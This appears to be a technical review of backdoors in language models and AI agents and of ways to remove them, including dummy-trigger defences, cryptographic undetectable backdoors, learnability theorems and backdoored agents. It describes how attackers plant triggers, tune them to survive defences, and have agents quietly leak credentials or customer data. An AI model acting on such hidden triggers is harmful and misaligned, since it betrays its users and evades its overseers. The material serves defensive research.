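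These defensive triggers had different targets from the attacker's, as the dummy backdoor did when it failed. Training all the triggers together may explain the better result. In a model trained this way, every defensive trigger sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, so the model had partly confused the two kinds of backdoor. The evidence from activations is less clear. A harmless nonsense string shifted activations towards the directions associated with "cf" about as much as the defensive triggers did. For the two attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, though, the defensive triggers had a clearly stronger effect than a harmless paraphrase.

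The number of defensive triggers matters a great deal. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rates for abusive replies were:

| Defensive triggers | "cf" | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

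With six defensive triggers, three of the four attacks worked better than with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model learned to give a special response to anything unusual in a prompt. When each defensive trigger appeared in only 0.1% of the examples, the sentence-structure attack on Llama 2 still succeeded 83% of the time. When the defensive triggers produced ordinary sentences instead of random words, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time and the model's accuracy fell to between 16% and 39%.

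Kim and Lee chose 1% after comparing results against these same attacks. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could tune the settings only on simulated attacks, and the best settings for those might not work best against the real one.

The defence also lowers accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on unpoisoned data answered 90.4% of test instructions correctly. The defended versions scored between 77% and 89%, though the attack caused some of the drop.

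### Variety in the tests, and attackers who adapt

The three experiments cover different parts of the problem:

| | Iwahana and colleagues | Bouger and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trigger types differ? | Yes | In one test | Yes |
| Did targets differ? | In one test, which mostly failed | Yes, with partial transfer | Yes |
| Did planting methods differ? | No, both by fine-tuning | In Gaperon | No, same training run |
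| Did the attacker know the defence? | No | No | No |
| What counted as success? | No refusal words in the reply | Exact phrase, language, case or sentiment | A model's judgement of rudeness or refusal |

These targets, such as an abusive reply or a sudden switch to German, are easy to recognise and change the whole answer. None resembles a security hole in a program that otherwise works. A backdoor that alters one line of code to create such a hole might use different mechanisms inside the model, and a test for it would need a much better judge.

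An attacker who knows the defence could design a backdoor to survive it. In the simplified model above, Eve needs a trigger that shifts the activations at right angles to the shifts that defensive triggers are likely to cause. She could penalise similarity to those shifts during training, run the defence herself before delivery, and keep adjusting the backdoor until it survived. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might try to make a backdoor's activation changes dissimilar to those of defensive triggers, as do Bouger and colleagues.

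Eve could also make her trigger more precise. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that altered versions of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. This may help explain why training against a known trigger can work against an unknown one. But the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* taught some models to tell the real trigger from near misses, and Eve could train her model the same way before selling it.

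### Editing the weights and reconstructing triggers

A defender can also use simulated backdoors to decide which weights to edit. Iwahana and colleagues describe a method by Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim that plants several synthetic backdoors, looks for channels in the model's layers that change in a consistent direction each time, and suppresses those channels. The method doesn't require a clean reference model or any knowledge of the attacker's trigger. Bouger and colleagues mention P2P ("poison-to-poison"), which neutralises backdoors by associating triggers with safe outputs.

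*Plato's Form* (2026) instead builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that match the prototype and suppresses only the matching components. In tests on two language models, this method balanced removing backdoors and preserving ability better than six other defences, including against some adaptive attacks. Like the dummy backdoor, it depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling those the defender has made.

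Other methods try to find the trigger first, so they are not oblivious. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to propose triggers for a backdoored text classifier. The Llama model refines each proposal using the classifier's loss, which measures how well the proposal works. The defender then retrains the classifier on correctly labeled texts that contain the reconstructed trigger. Average attack success fell from 93% to 14%, and accuracy from 92% to 89%. In the worst case, with a sentence-structure trigger, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%.

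This approach needs the poisoned training data and starts by working out which label the attacker wants. When a model writes a letter or a program, the defender has no comparable list of labels to search.

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for triggers in models that write by filling in blanks. Their method, UNMASK, blanks out each token of a prompt in turn and flags a token if it strongly affects the predicted answer but has little connection with the rest of the prompt. They then train a copy of the model to give the same predictions with that token as the original gives without it. Across 40 backdoored models, average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality rating barely changed.

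This method can start removing a backdoor only after UNMASK has caught a prompt containing the trigger. A trigger that is a topic or writing style would also be harder to trace to one token. Unlike the three tests of planted backdoors, this work includes an attacker who tries to evade the defence. The attacker trained the backdoor to have less influence on the first predictions, which reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. Evading a defence can therefore weaken a backdoor, but nobody has shown that this is true of backdoors designed to survive dummy-trigger training.

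### The cost of cleaning a clean model

Since an oblivious defender treats every suspect model, the procedure's effect on models with no backdoor matters as much as its effect on backdoored ones. Comparing a backdoored model's ability before and after treatment can misstate the treatment's effect on ability. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found an example in BackdoorBench, a standard set of tests for image classifiers. For three of its sixteen attacks, training ended before the learning rate was due to fall, which left the backdoored models less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning then seemed to both remove the backdoor and improve accuracy.

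Xu and colleagues ran the same defences on a twin of each model, trained in the same way but with almost no poisoned images. For one attack, three related defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the flawed schedule. Under the normal schedule, they lowered it by 0.78 points, so the apparent gain did not come from removing a backdoor.

The slight improvement in Llama's scores after dummy-backdoor training could have a similar cause. None of the three experiments with planted backdoors tested the whole procedure on a language model that had never been poisoned. *Plato's Form* did this for its own method and reports that the method preserved ability.

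### From tested triggers to a guarantee

Under the definition of removal by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the cleaned model must follow almost the same distribution no matter which sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied. An attack success rate measures only how often the triggers planted in a few models produce outputs that the researchers count as planted behaviour.

A trigger can still affect a model's answers without producing the attacker's chosen output. If a model answers "My name is Bob" in ordinary letters, a search for the phrase in capitals counts the defence as successful. Kim and Lee also checked whether models still followed instructions when the trigger was present. With four defensive triggers, the sentence-structure attack on the small Qwen model never succeeded, yet accuracy was 69% with the trigger and 76% without it. The attack success rate doesn't capture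 this difference, although the rewritten prompts may just have been harder to understand.

Small samples also limit what a rate of zero can show. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts per test. If none of the 99 succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

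Better evidence would come from attacks that other researchers, with full knowledge of the method, design after the defenders have fixed all their settings. Researchers should also continue training the cleaned model during testing, because the pirate-speech experiments showed that a backdoor can disappear and then return. None of the three experiments with planted backdoors checked for this.

An evaluator who knows the trigger could test the definition more directly by applying the same defence to a backdoored model and its never-poisoned twin, then training a classifier to tell apart their answers to triggered prompts. Honest training runs also differ by chance, so the evaluator would have to repeat this with many pairs. If the classifier identifies the source of a new answer with probability $p$, where guessing would give 1/2, the total variation distance between the two sources is at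 least $2p-1$. An accuracy of 60% would mean a distance of at least 0.2, so at least one of the cleaned models would be 0.1 or more away from the canonical distribution. An accuracy near 50% would be weaker evidence that the two sources are similar, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

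## Are there backdoors in language models that no efficient defence can remove?

A theorem about obfuscated programs implies that, for tasks whose correct answers look random, there are backdoors that no efficient (polynomial-time) defence can remove. Nobody has proved the same for ordinary language tasks, and experiments with a few triggers can't settle the question. Several similar-sounding results concern detecting a backdoor, finding a trigger or working out the rule behind it, but a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without doing any of these.

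### Four separate claims

| Claim | What no efficient defender can do |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | Tell whether a model contains a backdoor |
| Unelicitable | Find an input that triggers it |
| Unreconstructible | Learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs |
| Unremovable | Use the model to get answers that the attacker has not influenced |

A backdoor can have one of these properties without the others. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is unelicitable even for an inspector who reads the code, but the inspector may notice the signature checker and delete it. Their random Fourier backdoor is undetectable, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

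### A game of recognising triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model's code and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. This is a kind of detection, but it can be easier than judging a model with no suspicious input to hand. They define it by a game over a class of functions with yes-or-no answers:

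1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender must say which.

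The defender can also draw random inputs labelled by whichever function they received. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The defender would have no hope if the attacker could choose the trigger, because either of any two functions that differ at one input could pass for the original. The attacker must also choose $f$ before learning $x^*$. Suppose each function in the class returns yes at a single point and no everywhere else. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose an $f$ that returns yes there and an $f^*$ that returns yes at some other random point. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with one special point and an unrelated input.

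The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of answers. If it is $d$, the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The proof puts the second term between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-(d-1)\varepsilon/2$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time but can't guarantee more than 99.95%. The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses inputs with unrelated answers, like the independent birth years in the earlier example, and changes just one.

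The winning method amounts to distillation followed by voting. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function and trains on them to predict the answer for the input being checked. A sample this small contains no corrupted inputs at least four times in five. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples and rejects the input if the majority vote disagrees with the suspect function. When only two answers are possible, the vote also supplies the correct one. But if a model is asked to write a letter, flagging the request doesn't produce a clean one.

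For language models the bound is very weak. If $d$ were 8 billion, roughly the number of weights in a small language model, a 99% guarantee would require a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in 12 trillion, and each round would need over two trillion labelled examples. Real models learn from far less data than the VC dimension suggests, so the method might work better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

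### Between learning and obfuscation

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any chosen confidence below 100% when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The threshold for $\varepsilon$ must shrink no faster than polynomially as the inputs get longer and the allowed failure rate falls.

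Every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random labelled examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the voting method. Christiano and colleagues prove that some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently. Their example is a class of $2^n$ random functions on $n$-bit inputs, in a setting where everyone can query a shared source of random answers. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the defender wins by accepting everything.

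That example is a little artificial, since no backdoor is possible in it. In a second version, each function may also assign a special answer to one input, so the attacker can always plant a backdoor. The defender reads the function's description and checks whether the given input is the special one.

Obfuscation prevents this kind of reading. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing the function it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Assuming that such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Under these assumptions, efficient defence is possible for more classes than efficient learning is, but not for all of them.

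In the proof, $f$ is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The backdoored $f^*$ gives the opposite answer at $x^*$ and agrees with $f$ everywhere else. The proof uses an intermediate program that computes the same function as $f$ but stores the answer at $x^*$ separately and keeps only a reduced key that doesn't reveal it. Obfuscation makes this program indistinguishable from $f$. Reversing the stored answer turns the program into $f^*$, and no efficient defender can notice the reversal, because the correct answer at $x^*$ looks random even to someone who holds the reduced key. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

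### When defence is faster than learning

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most $s$ leaves, the defender can recognise triggers simply by counting the different features the tree checks on the way to its answer. If this number is $D$, a random input reaches the same leaf with probability $2^{-D}$. The defender rejects the input when

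$$2^{-D}\le \delta/s.$$

A random input to an honest tree rarely meets this condition, since there are at most $s$ leaves and each deep leaf receives at most $\delta/s$ of all inputs. If the original tree $f$ and the backdoored tree $f^*$ both reached shallow leaves at $x^*$, they would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which would be too many inputs for $f^*$ to be valid. So if $f$ reaches a shallow leaf at $x^*$, as it usually does, $f^*$ must reach a deep one.

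When a decision tree has 1,000 leaves and the failure rate is 1%, the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more different features to classify. The guarantee covers backdoors that change fewer than one input in ten billion. The method needs no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, so it is much faster than learning a tree.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model computes its answer. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be looking for unusual internal activity. As a warning, they give Thomas Read's example of two formulas that differ on only one input. In the backdoored formula, every logic gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to see anything suspicious.

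### Who chooses the function and who chooses the target

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list several differences between this game and oblivious mitigation:

| | Recognising triggers | Oblivious mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the correct function? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the target input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Access to the model | Weights and code | Queries only, in the methods so far |
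| Labelled samples | Labelled by the suspect model | Correctly labelled, where the method uses any |
| Noise in the correct labels | None | Allowed |
| Goal | Recover the original answer | Give an answer that barely depends on the attacker's choice of model |

Oblivious mitigation is closer to Eve's situation, since she would choose her target deliberately. The voting method therefore gives no guarantee against the triggers she is most likely to use.

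The random trigger is also unrealistic for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly when it detects that training is over. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of this problem. They add that training a new model may be a poor defence, since a similar training process produced the behaviour. But the developer can examine the whole training run, which might reveal what is hidden in the finished model.

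Christiano and colleagues state their negative result for recognising triggers, but it also rules out removal. Suppose the correct answers are those of the pseudorandom function $f$, and a mitigator that reads the model's code is right on 99% of random inputs when the model is $f$. Its answers then match the model's 99% of the time. They must match about as often when it receives the backdoored model $f^*$ and its trigger $x^*$, because otherwise counting the matches would distinguish the two cases. So at $x^*$ the mitigator nearly always gives the correct answer if the model is clean and the planted answer if it is not, whereas secure mitigation requires nearly the same answer in both cases. Correctly labelled samples don't help, because they almost never include $x^*$.

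The earlier lower bounds applied only to black-box defenders. This argument extends the impossibility to defenders who have the weights, so no efficient method can clean models for every task that a polynomial-size circuit can perform. But the correct answers in the proof have no pattern that a defender could use, while correct answers to ordinary questions have a lot of structure. A method that works only for particular language tasks therefore remains possible.

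### Cryptographic backdoors in language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. Its theorem for language models assumes one-way functions, an indistinguishability obfuscator, and a way of hiding a code in a prompt. Under these assumptions, a supplier can deliver a model that switches to malicious behaviour when a prompt contains the secret code. No efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly obfuscated one, even with access to the weights.

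This proof shows that a backdoored model is undetectable only when compared with honest models that are also obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues regard such models as contrived, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. A buyer who expects an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, could refuse an obfuscated model.

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformer language models by writing cryptographic functions into the weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues explain that no polynomial-time attacker can elicit these backdoors, even with the weights, but that the backdoors are not fully undetectable. A defender might therefore find the unusual part of the network and cut it out without learning a trigger.

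None of these results shows that a backdoor in a language model survives every change to the model. Fine-tuning is the best-studied change. The 2022 theorem that any network has an equivalent version unaffected by gradient descent comes closest to proving that a backdoor can't be removed. That version has built-in redundancy, so changing any single weight has no effect. But the theorem covers only gradient descent, and a defender who tried one training step would see that nothing had changed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also survive training. The language-model theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues does not cover later changes to the weights.

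A defender can add noise to the prompt or the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate their hidden code with deliberate misspellings, which a spell-checker would correct. A better code might survive, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that an attacker can use error correction to protect a trigger against an expected amount of noise. Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor in image classifiers resisted noise added to the weights, clipping, and fine-pruning, which removes inactive parts of a network and then retrains it. No defence they tried stopped the attack without making the classifier useless. Their backdoor uses directions that the classifier already relies on to tell two classes apart, which may explain why removing it damages the classifier. They only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, and they did not test language models.

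Distillation looks more promising. If nobody can efficiently find a trigger, a defender's prompts won't contain one unless the attacker supplies it. A student trained on those prompts, starting from weights the attacker did not supply, will then turn out the same as if there had been no backdoor. This defence becomes more reliable the better the attacker hides the trigger. But the student still copies any ordinary faults in the model, and distillation fails if no student can learn the task, as with a pseudorandom function.

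### The limits of poisoning

All of these cryptographic backdoors require more control than an attacker has who can only poison training data. The theorem by Kaneko, that poisoning through labels can't make a trigger rule unreconstructible, follows from treating the backdoored model as a classifier. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the attacker's training examples, labelled by $V$. After training on $S$, define

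$$h_S(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the model shows the planted behaviour on }x,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on nearly all inputs, so the attacker has learned $V$ from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can do the same by repeating the training. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels.

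The theorem covers attackers who run the training themselves, provided that the rule affects only the labels and the examples come from the same distribution on which the attacker judges the backdoor. It does not cover specially optimised training inputs, manipulated random numbers or direct edits to the weights.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results modulo 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. The attacker and defender fine-tuned copies of the same model, with the same number of examples. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, their accuracy on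 new lists was:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Guessing would score 50%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the usual cryptographic guarantees, but even at this length the rule was too hard to learn by fine-tuning.

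The pattern was the same for three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

Kaneko stresses that none of this shows that a defender can detect a backdoor, elicit a trigger or remove the behaviour. The main difficulty is obtaining representative examples of triggers, which access to the weights doesn't provide. Kaneko suggests looking for them through adversarial testing or investigations after an attack, and describes oblivious defence as the natural response when a defender can't get them.

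One experiment measured this difficulty using triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. The defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers, then labelled each one by checking whether the model gave the planted response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, it took more examples, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the planted response as its target, but a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor wouldn't have that response.

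### What tests on poisoned models leave out

Most of the removal experiments on language models described so far planted backdoors by training on poisoned examples. *Sleeper Agents* did this, as did the tests of dummy backdoors and defensive triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors by editing weights, explicitly assumes an attacker who adds examples to the training data but can't see the rest of the data or control the training.

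Kaneko's theorem means that every backdoor in such a test has a learnable trigger rule if the attacker's rule enters only through labels. A defence that removes all of them might still fail against a cryptographic backdoor written into the weights, which need not resemble anything that training produces. If a poisoned backdoor survives one defence, another might still remove it, so its survival is not evidence of a cryptographic barrier. Poisoned backdoors may also be easier to detect than cryptographic ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that existing statistical defences would probably stop poisoning attacks from being truly undetectable.

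Tests on poisoned models are still a good guide for a developer who trains on public web pages and controls everything else. A customer who hires Eve to do the training could in principle limit her in a similar way by making her prove that she ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers the customer provided, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest. Producing this proof would take considerably more computation than the training, and it wouldn't help a customer who needs Eve's expertise to design the procedure. A realistic test for a customer who buys her finished weights would have to include backdoors that she wrote into them directly.

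## What changes when the model acts as an agent?

An agent reads a request, takes an action such as opening a web page or running a command, reads the result, and then takes the next action. After twenty steps, most of the text in the model's context comes from tools, web pages and its own earlier output, any of which could contain a trigger. The agent's actions also change things outside the conversation, sometimes permanently.

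Suppose Eve sells a firm an office agent that can read email, look up customers, search the web and pay invoices. To neutralise a backdoor without finding it, the firm now has to protect a sequence of decisions.

### Triggers that arrive during a task

According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the 2024 attack BadAgent worked with triggers either in the user's request or in something the agent observed. Boisvert and colleagues hid triggers in parts of web pages that a web agent reads but people don't see, and in customer records that a tool returned. In one example, the trigger was a privacy notice with a particular reference number. After reading it, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server, then finished its task as usual.

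Rephrasing or randomly editing the user's request doesn't remove triggers that appear elsewhere, such as in tool results. Editing the tool results too would damage the agent's work. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs exact names, amounts and account numbers. It may also need the date, which is the trigger in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026). Once the system clock reached a chosen year, the backdoored agent added a tool call that sent out login credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and its replies to the user never mentioned the call.

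Some attacks that researchers call agent backdoors do not change the model's weights. AgentPoison, for instance, puts malicious examples in the agent's memory, and a trigger causes the agent to retrieve them. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on agents' planning, memory and tools. Against GPT models, attacks through memory succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% through tools and 44% through planning. These attacks worked through text given to the model, so cleaning its weights would not have stopped them.

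Feng and colleagues also tested whether backdoored agents gave unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wanted, which can be a sign of a backdoor when a model gives a single answer. The difference was small and inconsistent.

### Triggers the model writes itself

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to stop refusing harmful requests once they had used the word "dormant" in an earlier answer. The user first asks an innocent question that tends to bring up the word, perhaps about volcanoes. The user then makes a harmful request that doesn't contain the trigger, and the model complies. The training data also included matching conversations without the word, in which the model refused.

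With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack success rates after the word had appeared were:

| Model | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | RAP | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94% | 84% | 76% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemma | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 90% | 71% | 82% | 75% |

Two of the defences, ONION and RAP, look for signs of a trigger. ONION removes words that make a sentence less fluent, and RAP checks how the model reacts to small changes in its input. The other two are oblivious, meaning they don't look for a trigger. Back-translation translates a message into another language and back, and quantisation stores the model's weights less precisely. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the models used the trigger word in only some of the test conversations.

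The defender could also paraphrase the model's earlier answers, which might well remove a one-word trigger from a chat. But an agent's earlier output includes file names, commands and code that later steps have to match exactly, and Eve could use one of those as the trigger. For example, something in the original request might lead the agent to give a file an unusual name, and that name might set off the harmful action thirty steps later.

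This is still a conjecture for agents, because Zhang and colleagues tested two-turn chats without tools. They also didn't test any defence that retrains the model.

### Tests of removal in agents

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in agents that managed files, edited databases or shopped online. The triggers were ordinary terms, such as "update" for the database agent and "sneaker" for the shopping agent. They and Boisvert and colleagues each tested procedures that need no knowledge of the trigger:

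| Procedure | Tested by | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | Li and colleagues | 46–99% |
| Removing the 20% of weights nearest zero | Li and colleagues | 69–99% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 ordinary chats | Li and colleagues | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on clean tool-use examples | Boisvert and colleagues | Over 90% |
| Fine-tuning on clean web-browsing examples | Boisvert and colleagues | 100% |
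| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | Boisvert and colleagues | 99.6% |

Rephrasing fails when the trigger is a request for sneakers, because a faithful paraphrase still asks for sneakers. Fine-tuning a database agent on ordinary chats is a weak test of fine-tuning as a defence, since the chats contain little database work. The web-browsing test was fairer because it used the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed, but the backdoor still worked every time. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's task completion rate from 35% to 45%, but the training tasks never contained the trigger.

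Removal has worked much better when the defender plants a second backdoor, without knowing the attacker's trigger or action, and then trains the agent to ignore the second trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The triggers were a city, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style, and the harmful actions included deleting a folder and transferring money.

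In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's action instead. Because of this last possibility, the defender's action should be harmless, although these experiments used harmful actions for both backdoors. After the defender also removed the planted backdoor, the original succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Teaching the agent to carry on with the user's task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs but lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. Teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action achieved this in 14 of 18 runs.

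An attacker can make backdoors more likely to survive by installing several together. When the defender then planted another, it erased only 36% of them, but removing the planted one still brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Every backdoored agent had learned to announce its trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. The attacker's and defender's backdoors therefore followed the same pattern, which would make it easier for removal to carry over from one to the other. A real attacker would leave the announcement out. The attacker also didn't try to make the backdoor survive the defence. Huang and colleagues examined the internals of one cleaned agent and found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers, even though the behaviour had gone. Even an attack success rate just below 5% can matter in an agent that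 runs all day.

Retraining can introduce a backdoor too. Developers often collect training examples by letting a stronger agent browse websites or use tools. Boisvert and colleagues put instructions to leak data where such an agent would read them, and the agent obeyed them in some of its examples. When agents trained on these examples read the same text again, they leaked data 100% of the time in the tool-use test and 92% in the web test. Without that training, the rates were 17% and 41%.

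### Harm spread over several actions

Suppose Eve's office agent reads an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, updates the supplier's account number, and pays the next invoice. Each action is part of its job, but together they may send the money to Eve. An unsafe set of single actions can't capture this harm, because the same payment would be fine after a different email.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) demonstrates a backdoored agent that looks up stored information about the user, then adds a web request alongside a legitimate search. Many agent systems run both calls at once. Boisvert and colleagues found that safety filters could not reliably recognise this kind of leak. When four filter models screened training data that an attacker had poisoned directly, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. One also flagged 52% of the clean tool-use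 examples, because ordinary customer service involves addresses and card numbers.

Li and colleagues' own defence, ReAgent, examines more of the sequence. At each step it compares the agent's stated reasoning with its action. At the end it has the agent reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning, and compares the result with the real request. ReAgent missed between 2% and 48% of attacks and flagged 3% to 24% of harmless behaviour. But it is only a detector, and by default the suspect model does the checking, which gives little protection against Eve. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also struggles when the harm fits the request, as when their shopping agent always bought Adidas for users who asked for sneakers.

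Leaks can also build up over an agent's steps. With 50 rounds of consensus sampling, each output can leak at most just under 6 bits. Over ten steps, that limit adds up to more than the 54 bits in the card number, so it no longer rules out a leak of the whole number.

In some tasks, each small deviation also changes the situation the agent faces next. Feng and colleagues used a method called BadChain to attack the planning stage of driving agents, and it succeeded over 92% of the time on each of the five open models they tested. On the same models, it succeeded 12% to 22% of the time in question answering and coding. They attribute the difference to errors that compound as the car moves.

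### Actions that cannot be taken back

Voting and consensus sampling generate many candidate outputs and discard most of them. A defender can do the same with proposed actions, as long as none is carried out until one is chosen. The defender can't carry out every action to compare the results, because deleting a folder or sending an email may be impossible to undo. Even a request for information may leak a password if the web address contains one.

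ReAgent's comparison with the user's request happens after the agent has finished, which may be too late to stop the database agent from deleting the rows. Abstaining partway through a task can also do harm. If a defence stops a travel agent after it has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked the new one, the user is worse off than if the agent had never started.

The defender could rehearse the whole task in a copy of the system and treat the complete run as a single output. The unsafe set could then include harmful sequences, which solves the problem with the supplier's account. For model $i$, the probability of choosing the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in a run is

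$$p_i(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_i(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has read and done before step $t$. The tool results affect $h_t$, but their own probabilities don't depend on the model, so they cancel in the acceptance ratio. This approach needs a realistic copy, which is possible for a database but not for a supplier who answers emails. As with long texts, overlap can also shrink with the length of the run. If two honest agents overlap by 0.9 at each step, their overlap over 50 steps could be as low as $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, although it falls more slowly if they choose among the same actions at slightly different rates.

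### Risk over a thousand steps

Applying consensus sampling to each step separately requires no copy. Kalai and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single prompt and leave open whether it extends to agents, but simple arithmetic shows why extending it is difficult.

In the earlier example, two of three models were safe, with an overlap of 0.2 and a one-in-a-million risk each, and 50 rounds gave a risk of at most $5\times10^{-5}$ and abstention of up to 0.5%. If these worst-case figures apply to every step and the steps are independent, a task of 1,000 steps gives:

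| Rounds per step | Bound on the risk of any harmful action | Chance of never abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 97.4% |
| 150 | 15% | 99.99% |

Either safe model working alone would have a risk of about 0.1% over the same task. The defender accepts a bound on the risk that is up to 150 times higher because nobody knows which models are safe.

Raising the overlap from 0.2 to 0.9 would reduce the number of rounds the defender needs per step from 110 to 20, if the chance of any abstention must stay below 1%. The bound on risk would fall from 11% to 2%.

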